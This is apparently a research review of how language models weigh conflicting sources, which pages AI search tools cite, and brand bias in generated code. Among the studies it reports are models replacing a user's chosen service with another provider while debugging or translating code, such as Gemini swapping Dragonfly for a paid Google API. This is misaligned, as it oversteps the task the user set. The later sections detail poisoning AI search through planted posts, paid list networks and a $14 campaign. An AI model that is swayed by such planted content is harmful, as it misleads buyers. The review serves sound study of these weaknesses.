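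Each model had to choose answer A or answer B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to A and compared this with the same question without sources:

SP = P(A with sources shown) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.70 when A comes from a newspaper and B from a private individual. The score is the difference, 0.20, or 20 points in favour of the newspaper. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for the answer itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because a table's position can affect the model's choice.

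All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Overall, they favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of them favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while an academic title helped an individual only slightly.

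In another test, the models could also say that the question was unanswerable, which was the sensible reply. Eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 13%, and the ranking of sources hardly changed.

Practitioners usually appear in search results as individuals, under a personal name or forum username. If models rank sources in the same order on product questions, they would favor a newspaper article that repeats a pump maker's press release over a technician's post about the pump. This is an inference, because the experiment included no companies and no subjects on which a technician would know more than a newspaper. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that expertise can reverse the order. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

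The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Current systems that reason before answering might behave differently.

### Repetition within the prompt

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could overturn this order. They set a claim from a government agency, the most favoured type of source, against one from social media users, the least favoured, and presented the social media claim in three ways.

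| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in SP, in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |

All the models switched to the social media claim in the first two cases but kept favouring the government agency in the third. One user saying the same thing twice moved the models almost as much as two users did, so most of the effect came from the repeated text. Some shift would be reasonable when a second user agrees, since that might be new evidence, but the same user repeating a claim adds no evidence.

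Repetition in training can have a similar effect, but here a single extra copy was enough. A search that returns several resellers' pages with the 0.35% rating could therefore lead a model to disregard one Backblaze table. Repetition could also hurt a seller if several sites copied the same mistaken forum post.

Repetition also affects models' answers when the text is more natural. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes tests with human-written arguments and web passages. Adding copies of evidence already in the prompt changed the answers by more than a negligible amount in all eight combinations of model and subject.

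### Two remedies for repetition

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model, as Schuster and colleagues did when they told models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility, and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the repetition effect and reduced the influence of a repeated source more than that of a real majority, as it should. In most cases, though, it didn't fully restore the original order.

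They also fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They gave a frozen copy of the model each conflict without repetition, and gave the copy in training the same conflict with one table repeated. The training penalised differences between the two copies' probabilities. A smaller part of the penalty, weighted at 20%, applied to prompts without repetition, so that the model would keep its usual preferences. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

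Combining this with a prompt about credibility reduced the repetition effect. When repeated text without a source competed with a government agency, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the repeated text came from social media users, the effect fell by 78.3%.

This training makes a model's preferences more stable but not more accurate. A model that ranks individuals last will still do so afterward. It is also unclear whether the training works on larger models or on ordinary web pages.

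Removing duplicates before they reached the model would have solved the problem in this experiment because the copies were identical. Real pages may reword a claim, so a system has to work out where it came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a useful rule for grading search systems. Pages that republish the same press release or datasheet count as one source, and a second source has to contribute its own measurements, interviews or data.

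### Whether newer models count copies correctly

Some of the newest models can weigh repeated reports almost perfectly if the prompt says how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly the errors of reports from one source were correlated, from 0 (independent reports) to 1 (exact copies). The prompt stated all these numbers, so there was an exact correct answer.

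Three agreeing reports from one source provide as much evidence as three independent reports if their correlation is 0, but only as much as one report if it is 1. The table shows how much weight the models gave these reports at correlations between 0 and 1.

| | Weight at correlation 0.3 | Weight at correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.274 |
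| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.177 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 |

Opus and Sol weighted the agreeing reports nearly correctly, while Haiku gave them too much weight and Luna too little. When the three reports were exact copies, Haiku gave them the weight of 2.9 reports instead of one. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of about 86% when it should be 65%. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning off and the other two with it on, which may explain part of the difference.

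Telling a model to count each source only once can also make its answers worse. Opus and Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases in which the reports were independent, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. For Haiku, the instruction helped when the reports were exact copies but hurt when they were independent. Backblaze's quarterly reports, for example, all come from one company, but each contains new failure counts, so counting them as one report would discard evidence.

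Web pages don't come with a statement of how their errors are correlated. The experiment shows that the strongest models can do the calculation, but not that they would notice that nine product pages come from one press office. Shao and colleagues also cite *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) as evidence that models can recognise signs of shared origin or poor reliability and still not use them.

### Companies and stated interests

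Some studies include commercial sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) covers online shops such as Amazon and AliExpress, as well as news outlets and journals, and reports that models, particularly large ones, strongly prefer some sources over others. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that a model's preference for a site can outweigh how well an item meets the user's request. But these tests compare one shop or site with another, not a seller with a user of its product.

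A more direct test would keep a claim the same and vary only whether its author profits from it. People react to such information. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites earlier work in which people found scientific research less credible after learning it was privately funded.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tests models on workplace message threads, written for the study, in which four sources give conflicting estimates. In some versions, a source discloses a conflict of interest. The main results average over threads with and without these disclosures, so they don't show whether disclosure made the models more cautious.

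Another approach is to give the model a background check on a source, describing its owners and funding. For *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) collected 6,709 background checks on media organisations from a website that documents media bias. In a small evaluation with 11 researchers, models answered questions on controversial topics better when they had background checks as well as search results.

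Writing the checks automatically was harder. GPT-3.5 reproduced only 22.7% of the facts in the human-written checks from memory, and 26.1% with Google searches. The missing facts included who funded a source. The most important fact about a pump maker's website, that the publisher sells the pump, should be much easier to supply. These studies did not test whether models would make good use of it.

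### Relevance and the appearance of rigour

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), an early study, tested how the content and style of web pages influence a model. It used real pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question mattered much more than its style. Scientific references and a confident tone had little effect or made a page slightly less convincing.

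This could help a seller who writes a page for each question customers ask. A page headed "How reliable is the Exos X24?" matches the question better than a long forum thread that mentions failures halfway through, although the thread may contain better evidence.

Pradhan and Goley found that presentation can matter a great deal when all the sources address the same question. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on threads about venture capital, marketing and public health. One source disagreed with the other three, and the researchers varied how it supported its estimate. They measured its influence as follows:

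influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the others)

Suppose three sources put a disk's failure rate at 3% and a fourth puts it at 0.35%. If the model answers 1.2%, the fourth source has moved the answer about two-thirds of the way from 3% to 0.35%, so its influence is 0.68.

A bare claim had very little influence. Adding a plausible method and statistics made it much more influential, even when the statistics were impossible. One source gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% for a sample of 2,400 customers, but an interval from a sample of that size should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, not 0.06. Overall, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

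The dissenting source's influence on Opus 4.5 was 0.68 when its statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. For GPT-5.4, the scores were 0.58 and 0.48. When the researchers showed these models only the claim with the impossible interval and asked for a statistical review, both identified the flaw every time. The models could do the check but usually didn't when combining several sources.

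A checklist of the exact statistical tests to perform reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Opus became better at telling the two apart, but most of the other models didn't improve as much.

These results suggest that a datasheet with precise figures and a description of its test method will influence a model more than a technician who writes "we lost about one in thirty this year". But practitioners can also be more persuasive if they report how many units they ran and for how long, as Backblaze does.

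A reputable source can also make a model sound more certain without making it more accurate. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o scientific evidence containing the right answer, from either an authoritative source or an anonymous post or individual. Both models expressed more confidence when the source was authoritative, but they weren't always more accurate. A confident answer is therefore weak evidence that the model chose well between two documents.

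### Recognising a poor source and ignoring it

A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly but fail to act on that judgement. *The SMeL Test* gives clear examples of the second problem. It uses documents about invented subjects, written in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums, fan fiction and conspiratorial texts with no named author. The prompt tells the model to ignore untrustworthy documents. The model should decline to answer in the first task below and rely on the encyclopedia in the others.

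| Task | GPT-4o errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro errors | o3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an unattributed text contains an answer | 99.3% | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| An encyclopedia contradicts the unattributed text | 11.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| An encyclopedia contradicts a Reddit post | 27.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Write a summary from an encyclopedia and the unattributed text | 20.5% | 8.0% | 42.2% |
| Write a summary from an encyclopedia and a Reddit post | 60.2% | 57.3% | 60.8% |

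Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 reason before answering, which helped greatly when two documents contradicted each other but much less in the other tasks. o3 always copied the unattributed text when no other document answered the question, and it did worse than the older GPT-4o at summarising. In one case, Gemini noted that a fan fiction story wasn't a factual source but still included a grant programme from it in its summary.

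The first task resembles a search about a pump that returns only the manufacturer's page. Such a page is far more reliable than a conspiratorial text, but the result suggests that a model may repeat whatever answer it has instead of saying that the evidence is too weak.

However, the test's ranking of sources doesn't suit product questions. It counts a summary as wrong if a Reddit post influenced it, even though a Reddit thread may be the best public record of how a pump fails. Training a model to do well on this test might teach it to ignore practitioners.

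Learn2Discern, the benchmark Ashkinaze and colleagues used to test how models respond to news outlets, separates judging an outlet's reliability from acting on that judgment. The models rated the outlets with moderate accuracy but only partly acted on their ratings, so better knowledge of sources would solve only part of the problem. In a check on two smaller models, telling them that a web search had confirmed the outlet's statement made little difference to how much the outlet's reliability affected their responses.

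Newer models did improve at judging the claims themselves. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when an outlet contradicted it, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. Across all models and trials, though, initially wrong answers moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of trials against 21.3%). Models also made better use of outside information on subjects they already knew well. This is discouraging for specialised products, where users most need the retrieved documents to correct the model.

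*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopted a source's error more often when the error matched an answer already plausible to them. If a model learned the 0.35% rating in training, it may be especially likely to accept a retrieved page that repeats the rating as a forecast.

The sources a model says it trusts don't reliably predict which ones it will follow. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's choices but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction.

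### Stated accuracy and warnings

Models can use a source's track record if the prompt provides it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw 20 river forecasts from each of two villagers. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models gave new forecasts from the better villager 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence on a 100-point scale, and chose to consult that villager in at least 96% of trials. If someone compiled similar records for disk makers' ratings and operators' reports, a system could give them to a model.

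Small models have more trouble discounting a useless source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" and measured how the odds of X changed. Hints from a professor moved the answers more than hints from a dog or a friend, but all three had a substantial effect.

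In a further test with two of the models, the prompt stated how accurate the source was. If a source picks the right answer out of four with probability r and otherwise chooses a wrong one at random, it picks each wrong answer with probability (1 − r)/3. A model should therefore multiply the odds of the suggested answer by:

r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r)

At an accuracy of 25%, which is chance, this factor is 1 and the hint should have no effect. At 5% it is about 0.16, so the hint should make the suggested answer less likely. But both models moved towards the suggested answer at 25%, and even at 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds by about 360, but it multiplied them by about 4 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4-E2B.

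The models also moved slightly towards answers from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". On average, this hint multiplied the odds by about 1.6, enough to raise a probability of 25% to 34%. When the researchers put ordinary hints inside a mock search result, a warning not to trust the text reduced the hints' influence but didn't remove it. The models did move strongly away from X when the prompt included a professor's explicit statement that the answer was not X.

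These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether larger models behave the same way. For small models at least, labelling a vendor's page "promotional, do not trust" may not remove all of its influence.

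## Which sources AI search tools retrieve and cite

A model can weigh Seagate's 0.35% against Backblaze's 3.30% only if a search finds both pages. AI search tools retrieve more pages than they cite, so the links under an answer show only part of what the search found.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, recorded three tools' answers to commercial questions every day for 90 days, from June to September 2026. They collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most concern home internet in the United States, a consumer market with a few large brands. The rest concern software that helps architecture, engineering and construction firms write proposals, a niche market with many small vendors.

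Both researchers have a stake in the subject. They operate the monitoring platform that collected the answers, and the questions were written for companies that use it. They also thank the team at ktau.ai for help with the data. They used small models (GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Perplexity's Sonar) through the tools' APIs. The consumer apps and larger models may search differently.

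### From a question to a few links

The recorded answers contained links but not the searches that produced them, so Chen and Koudas sent the 651 home-internet questions to ChatGPT and Gemini 13 more times. For ChatGPT, they could also see the search queries and the ranked list of pages returned.

ChatGPT first rewrites the user's question as search queries. For example, "How reliable is the Exos X24?" might become "Exos X24 failure rate 2026", "Exos X24 vs Toshiba MG11" and two similar queries. On average, ChatGPT kept 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. The search returned about 26 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. All 22,315 web addresses that ChatGPT cited had appeared in its search results.

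ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth, and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. The order in which the model reads sources explains part of this difference. When the researchers showed the same eight sources in different orders, ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers if it came first and 43% if it came last. Gemini's model cited a source in 57–59% of answers, whatever its position.

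A high Google ranking doesn't guarantee that a page will appear in these results. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there. The results also vary widely between runs. When the same question was run twice on the same day, ChatGPT's queries overlapped by 2.7% and its cited pages by 15%, so a single run is weak evidence of which sources a tool usually cites.

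### Sellers' pages and forum threads

The three tools cited very different amounts and kinds of text in the home-internet data. "Providers' sites" here includes the sites of parent companies and dealers.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of pages cited | 2.0 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of answers with no links | 30.8% | 15.6% | 95.8% |
| Citations to providers' sites | 64.3% | 16.8% | 6.8% |

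Provider pages made up 64.3% of ChatGPT's citations and 16.8% of Gemini's, but Gemini cited far more pages per answer (10.1, compared with 2.0). It therefore cited slightly more provider pages per answer, about 1.7 to ChatGPT's 1.3. In the niche software market, vendors' sites received about half of each tool's citations.

Many of the home-internet questions were about prices, speeds or equipment, and a provider's own page is an obvious place to look those up. But brand pages were also cited more often than their rank would predict. Among pages ChatGPT retrieved at the same rank, brand pages had 1.71 times the odds of being cited and Reddit threads 0.30 times. If a page would otherwise have a 12% chance of being cited, those odds ratios would make the chance 19% for a brand page and 4% for a Reddit thread.

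The pages also differed in content, so this doesn't prove that the tools prefer certain sources. A provider's page may have answered the question more directly than a long thread. Still, Reddit made up 2.2% of ChatGPT's citations, compared with 13.1% of Gemini's, so a ChatGPT user is less likely than a Gemini user to be sent to a customer's account of an outage.

A forum thread that isn't cited may still have shaped the answer, because a model can use a page without linking to it. A link also doesn't show that the model accepted the page's claims.

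### Brands the model already knows

Chen and Koudas also asked the models, with search switched off, which brands and websites they would recommend for each question. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases when it had recommended that brand, and in 11% when it had not. At equal rank, recommended websites had 1.60 times the odds of being cited. What a model learned in training therefore affects retrieval too, and a brand mentioned often in training text may gain a second advantage when the model searches for it by name.

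In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that wasn't in the question, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand. Some of these names could have come from pages it read but didn't cite. Many of the others probably came from the model's memory, since brands on the model's own list had 5.8 times the odds of being named compared with other brands that had equal support in the cited pages.

A further experiment isolated the effect of brand and publisher names. The researchers prepared 60 sets of five products, each with a profile drawn from the brand's own pages and an excerpt from a third-party page. They had the models choose a top three from each set without searching, and showed or hid the names while leaving the facts and wording unchanged. Because identical prompts can produce different rankings, they used the variation between repeated runs as a baseline.

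For ChatGPT's model, revealing brand names changed how often products reached the top three by 2.1 times as much as repetition did. For Gemini's model, the change was 3.3 times as large. Revealing publisher names had a smaller effect, at 1.3 and 1.6 times. Well-known brands didn't always benefit from being named. With ChatGPT's model, the top-three rate fell 33 percentage points for Spectrum, a large cable company, but rose 12 points for Google Fiber and 16 for Loopio, a small software vendor.

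Marking down a cable company may be reasonable when the question is about fibre. But names also affected the results in another version, where the prompt stated that they had been assigned at random and carried no information. ChatGPT's model placed the same profile in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Because only the name changed, this difference is source preference in the strict sense.

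Small vendors depend more on what the search finds. In the niche market, a cited third-party page that named a vendor multiplied the odds of ChatGPT naming it by 39.7, compared with 4.2 in the home-internet market.

### Why studies report such different shares

Published figures on who gets cited seem to contradict each other. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025) found that AI search strongly favours "earned" media (independent news, review and comparison sites). These sites received 92.1% of ChatGPT's citations for US questions about consumer electronics. The paper comes from the same University of Toronto group as the 2026 study and advises companies on becoming more visible.

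*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 149,912 citations from five AI tools. Only 2.9% went to the site of the brand being tracked, while 75.2% went to other companies' pages. Kumar works at Ranqo, which sells tracking of how visible brands are in AI answers and generates articles for brands to publish.

The two studies define third parties differently, although both results could be summarised as "most citations go to third parties". Chen and Chen count a competitor's product page as "brand" because its owner sells products. Kumar includes it in the 75.2% because its owner is not the tracked brand.

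Suppose an answer about 24-terabyte disks cites one page from Seagate, two from rival disk makers, two from backup-software companies' blogs, one from Backblaze, three magazine reviews and one Reddit thread. With Seagate as the tracked brand, the published definitions would probably sort these ten pages as follows.

| Study whose definitions apply | Result |
|---|---|
| Chen and Chen | 60% brand, 30% earned, 10% social |
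| Kumar | 10% own site, 50% other companies, 30% media, 10% forums |
| Chen and Koudas | 30% vendors in the market, 70% third party |

Differences in definition explain only part of the gap. In Kumar, the tracked brand's own site and other companies' pages have a combined share of 78%, still far above most of the shares other studies found for sellers' sites.

| Study | Market | Tool | Citations to sellers' sites |
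|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Chen | Consumer electronics, US | ChatGPT | about 8% |
| Chen and Chen | Cars, US | ChatGPT | 18% |
| Chen and Chen | Software, US | ChatGPT | 27% |
| Chen and Chen | Consumer electronics | Perplexity | 32% |
| Chen and Koudas | Home internet, US | ChatGPT | 64% |
| Chen and Koudas | Home internet, US | Gemini | 17% |
| Chen and Koudas | Niche business software | All three | about 49% |
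| Kumar | 102 brands in many markets | Five tools | 78% |

Some markets have more independent writing than others. Many magazines review phones and cars, but few review proposal software for engineering firms, so a search on that subject mostly finds vendors. More than half of the brands in Kumar's data were small, which probably raised the corporate share. In the niche market Chen and Koudas studied, the client's site received 2.6% of citations and its competitors' sites received 46.7%, a pattern similar to Kumar's.

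The choice of questions also affects the results. Chen and Chen mostly asked for rankings, such as the ten best smartphones, which review sites publish. When they asked where to buy a product, ChatGPT cited more brand pages. Kumar counted citations only for prompts whose answers mentioned the tracked brand, which may have favoured pages that list the brand beside its competitors.

The tools also change. The ChatGPT model in the 2025 study was a search version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. No one has asked current models the 2025 questions using the same definitions, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 8% to 64% comes from the change in model and how much from the change in subject.

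Studies of citations can misidentify who owns a website. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Žatuchin, 2026) reports that 17.6% of 131,512 citations went to sites associated with the brand in question. An earlier version reported 14.3% for sites the brands owned, but Žatuchin withdrew that figure because he couldn't reproduce it. The original labels marked only one of Gemini's 23,032 citations as a company website because Gemini's links passed through a Google redirect address that hid the real sites. A partial correction raised the number to 1,477.

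A high share of citations for earned media can include little practitioner knowledge. A magazine may test a disk for a week and copy its failure rate from the datasheet. Forums, where users describe longer experience, received 3.3% of the citations in Kumar's data and almost none of ChatGPT's in the 2025 study.

### Generative engine optimization and its usual advice

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of getting AI systems to cite or repeat a company's content. Agencies advise companies to add FAQs, summary boxes, author details and structured data (hidden code that describes a page to machines), and to make their pages load faster.

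According to Kumar, the 2024 study that introduced GEO found that adding quotations, statistics or citations raised a page's visibility by roughly 25–40%. A later benchmark, C-SEO Bench, found that most such tactics don't help and several do harm. Chen and Koudas point out that both used a fixed set of documents, so neither tested whether a search would retrieve the page in the first place.

They instead tested the usual advice on 12,038 real pages, using this model:

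log₂(1 + citations) = website effect + page features × their weights + remainder

The website effect accounts for all differences in popularity between sites, so the weights compare pages within the same site. A weight of 0.19 means about 14% more citations (2^0.19 − 1). The percentages below compare pages with and without each practice, except for speed, where they show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

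| Practice | Comparing pages across websites | Comparing pages within a website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page | +11.7% | −1.1% |

Every practice appears to work in the first column, but none of the effects in the second is statistically distinguishable from zero. The columns differ because popular sites use these practices more. For example, FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter.

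To see how this misleads, suppose a popular site and an obscure one have 100 pages each. Every page on the popular site gets 20 citations and every page on the obscure site gets 5, whether or not it has an FAQ block. If 43 of the popular site's pages and 23 of the obscure site's pages have the block, pages with it average 14.8 citations and pages without it average 11.4, a 30% difference even though the block has no effect.

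The comparison within websites can't detect a benefit that a practice brings to a whole site. It is also observational, so pages may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. Even so, it gives agencies little support for selling FAQ blocks.

The evidence did support one kind of advice, which was to match pages closely to the questions people ask. Each standard deviation of improvement in how well a page's title matched came with 14.1% more citations, and the same improvement for its best paragraph came with 15.5% more. This again favours sellers who write a page for each question buyers ask.

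The gain is limited, however. All the page features together explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same site, while how often a page was retrieved and how often it ranked in the top five explained 32%. Chen and Koudas suggest that companies might gain more by getting accurate associations with their brand into what a model learns in training, but they haven't tested this.

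### Lists that put the author's product first

Ranked lists such as "10 best backup tools" were the most-cited content format in Kumar's data, at about 21% of all citations. The top product may belong to the list's author or a paying client. ChatGPT doesn't seem to favour the format itself. In Chen and Koudas's data, list pages had 0.54 times the odds of being cited at equal rank. Lists can still receive many citations if searches return them often enough.

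*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced a network in China that publishes lists for paying clients. The university researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, noted which accounts posted them, and searched for the other clients those accounts promoted. By repeating this process, they found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. They analysed 1,985 of these accounts and identified 466,357 probable paid articles.

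These accounts have almost no human audience. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers. Lists and similar buying recommendations grew from 16% of the network's paid articles there in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants added web search. One assistant cited a page that ranked a brand of the supplement quercetin first, for a "lung-clearing effect 87% ahead" of others.

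Tang and colleagues then asked nine assistants buyers' questions that the articles targeted. Of the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5% came from a known network account. The share rose to 7.2% with copies on other sites included, and to 20% with every page that named the client, though that last figure also includes genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant Wenxin had the highest share from known accounts, at 18%, while ChatGPT cited no pages from them.

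In a separate set of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time. The articles should not be credited with the whole 52%, because clients that had bought more articles were not named more often, and ChatGPT named clients in 43% of its answers even though it had cited no known network account in the first test. Some clients are probably well known for other reasons.

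The evidence of an effect is stronger for one client, a bicycle brand. Since June 2024 the network had published 1,185 articles naming the brand, and many described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers, and 51 of the 98 pages it cited mentioned the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

Filtering out lists may not solve the problem for long. In March 2026 a national television programme exposed the practice. By September, ranking titles had fallen from 50% to 18% of the network's paid articles on Bilibili, and titles that asked a buyer's question had become more common. The bicycle brand's campaign switched to articles that called such rankings misleading and then presented its "real" standing. Forum posts can also be planted, as 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes.

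### The invented concept

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how easily new posts enter AI answers. Southern (2026) covered the paper that October in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. The researchers work at Fudan University in Shanghai and had a Chinese state grant.

They first recorded which sites ten AI search tools cited most, then checked whether an ordinary person could post there. Of 22 publishing platforms they tried, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on nine platforms, covering an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing debate. Each article contained markers, such as made-up phrases or numbers, that would show whether an answer had used its text.

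Eight of the ten tools cited the invented concept within seven days, including all four English-language tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity). The percentages below include only answers from the day a tool first cited the planted articles.

| Topic | Tools that cited it | Answers citing a planted article | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
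| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the full week, across all topics and tools, only 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker. The headline result comes from the easiest case. Nobody else had written about the concept, so a search could find little besides the planted articles. Planted articles on the opinion topic had to compete with existing text and did much worse. In a follow-up with ten other invented topics, nine produced at least one citation or marker.

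A citation often didn't show that the tool had used the article's distinctive claims. Perplexity cited planted articles about the concept in 37.1% of these answers but never repeated a marker. A repeated marker shows only that the article's text appeared in the answer. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers endorsed the claims or whether readers believed them.

The maker of a specialised pump may be the only one who has written about it, in which case a search will find only the maker's account, however carefully the model reads. But outsiders can also fill that gap, even with false claims. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes a 2025 test by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. Ahrefs invented a paperweight company and planted false stories about it on other sites. Almost every tool tested repeated some of them,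 although the invented company's FAQ page denied them. A critic disputed Ahrefs's conclusions, but the result at least shows that AI search tools don't always favour the seller's version.

Where an article appears can matter more than how many copies exist. Liu and colleagues placed matched articles on platforms that AI search tools cited often and on platforms they rarely or never cited. In all five comparisons, the articles on often-cited platforms appeared in answers first. The best result for a rarely cited platform took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations within a week. An engineer who keeps repair notes on a personal site may also struggle to get them cited.

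The researchers paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote another invented topic, and the vendor delivered 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes. Within an hour of delivery, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competing text, so it doesn't show what the same purchase would achieve for a well-known disk.

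## Brand preferences in code, recommendations and agents' choices

An agent, a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, often chooses a product itself, whereas a search tool leaves the choice to the person who reads its answer. Someone who tells a coding agent to "add payments" may get one payment company's code without having compared it with any other.

### Concentration in generated code

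In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 17,014 programming prompts. The prompts covered 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting, each with at least five services from different providers. Some prompts were requests for new code. Others included code that already used one service, with an instruction to debug it, translate it into Java or extend it.

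For new code, the researchers measured concentration with the Gini index:

GI = sum of (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ / (n × sum of xᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers that appeared in any model's answers for the scenario, and xᵢ is how often the model under test used provider i, with providers ordered from least to most used. Equal use of all providers gives 0. The median across models and scenarios was 0.80.

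That number can result from very different situations. If one of five providers gets all 100 answers, the index is 4 × 100 / (5 × 100) = 0.80. If two of ten providers get 50 answers each, the index is (7 × 50 + 9 × 50) / (10 × 100), which is also 0.80. Plain shares are easier to interpret. In speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google's service, and across all seven models the share was more than 78.7%.

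An index of 0, meaning an even spread, is also a poor target. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of agents' library choices, rejects that baseline because competing libraries are rarely equally suitable.

For prompts that already contained code, Zhang and colleagues calculated a modification ratio, the share of cases in which the model replaced the user's service with another provider's. Models did this in 11,582 of 571,057 answers, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ratio, at 3.9%. Replacements were most common in debugging and translation. Some translation replacements may have been unavoidable, since a Python library may have no Java version.

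The researchers began the study after one of them asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a smart-home program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly. In a small study, 87% of participants accepted code without noticing such a change.

This case is not typical. Google was the most common replacement but made up only 14.9% of all replacements, so roughly 0.3% of all answers moved a user to Google.

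The researchers tested several prompts on a smaller set that deliberately included many cases prone to replacement. Asking GPT-4o to answer fairly and objectively didn't help, as its Gini index stayed about the same and its modification ratio rose from 26.9% to 35.8%. An explicit instruction to keep the named service cut the ratio to 7.5%, but a user has to suspect a replacement to think of adding that instruction. For new code, only asking for several versions with different services reduced concentration much, by 0.10 on average.

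### What coding agents chose in 2026

All seven of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Ong and Vikati (2026) tested three newer Claude models in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, giving Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests across four starter projects. No request named a tool. GitHub Actions accounted for 94% of the agent's picks for automated building and testing, and Stripe for 91% of its picks for payments.

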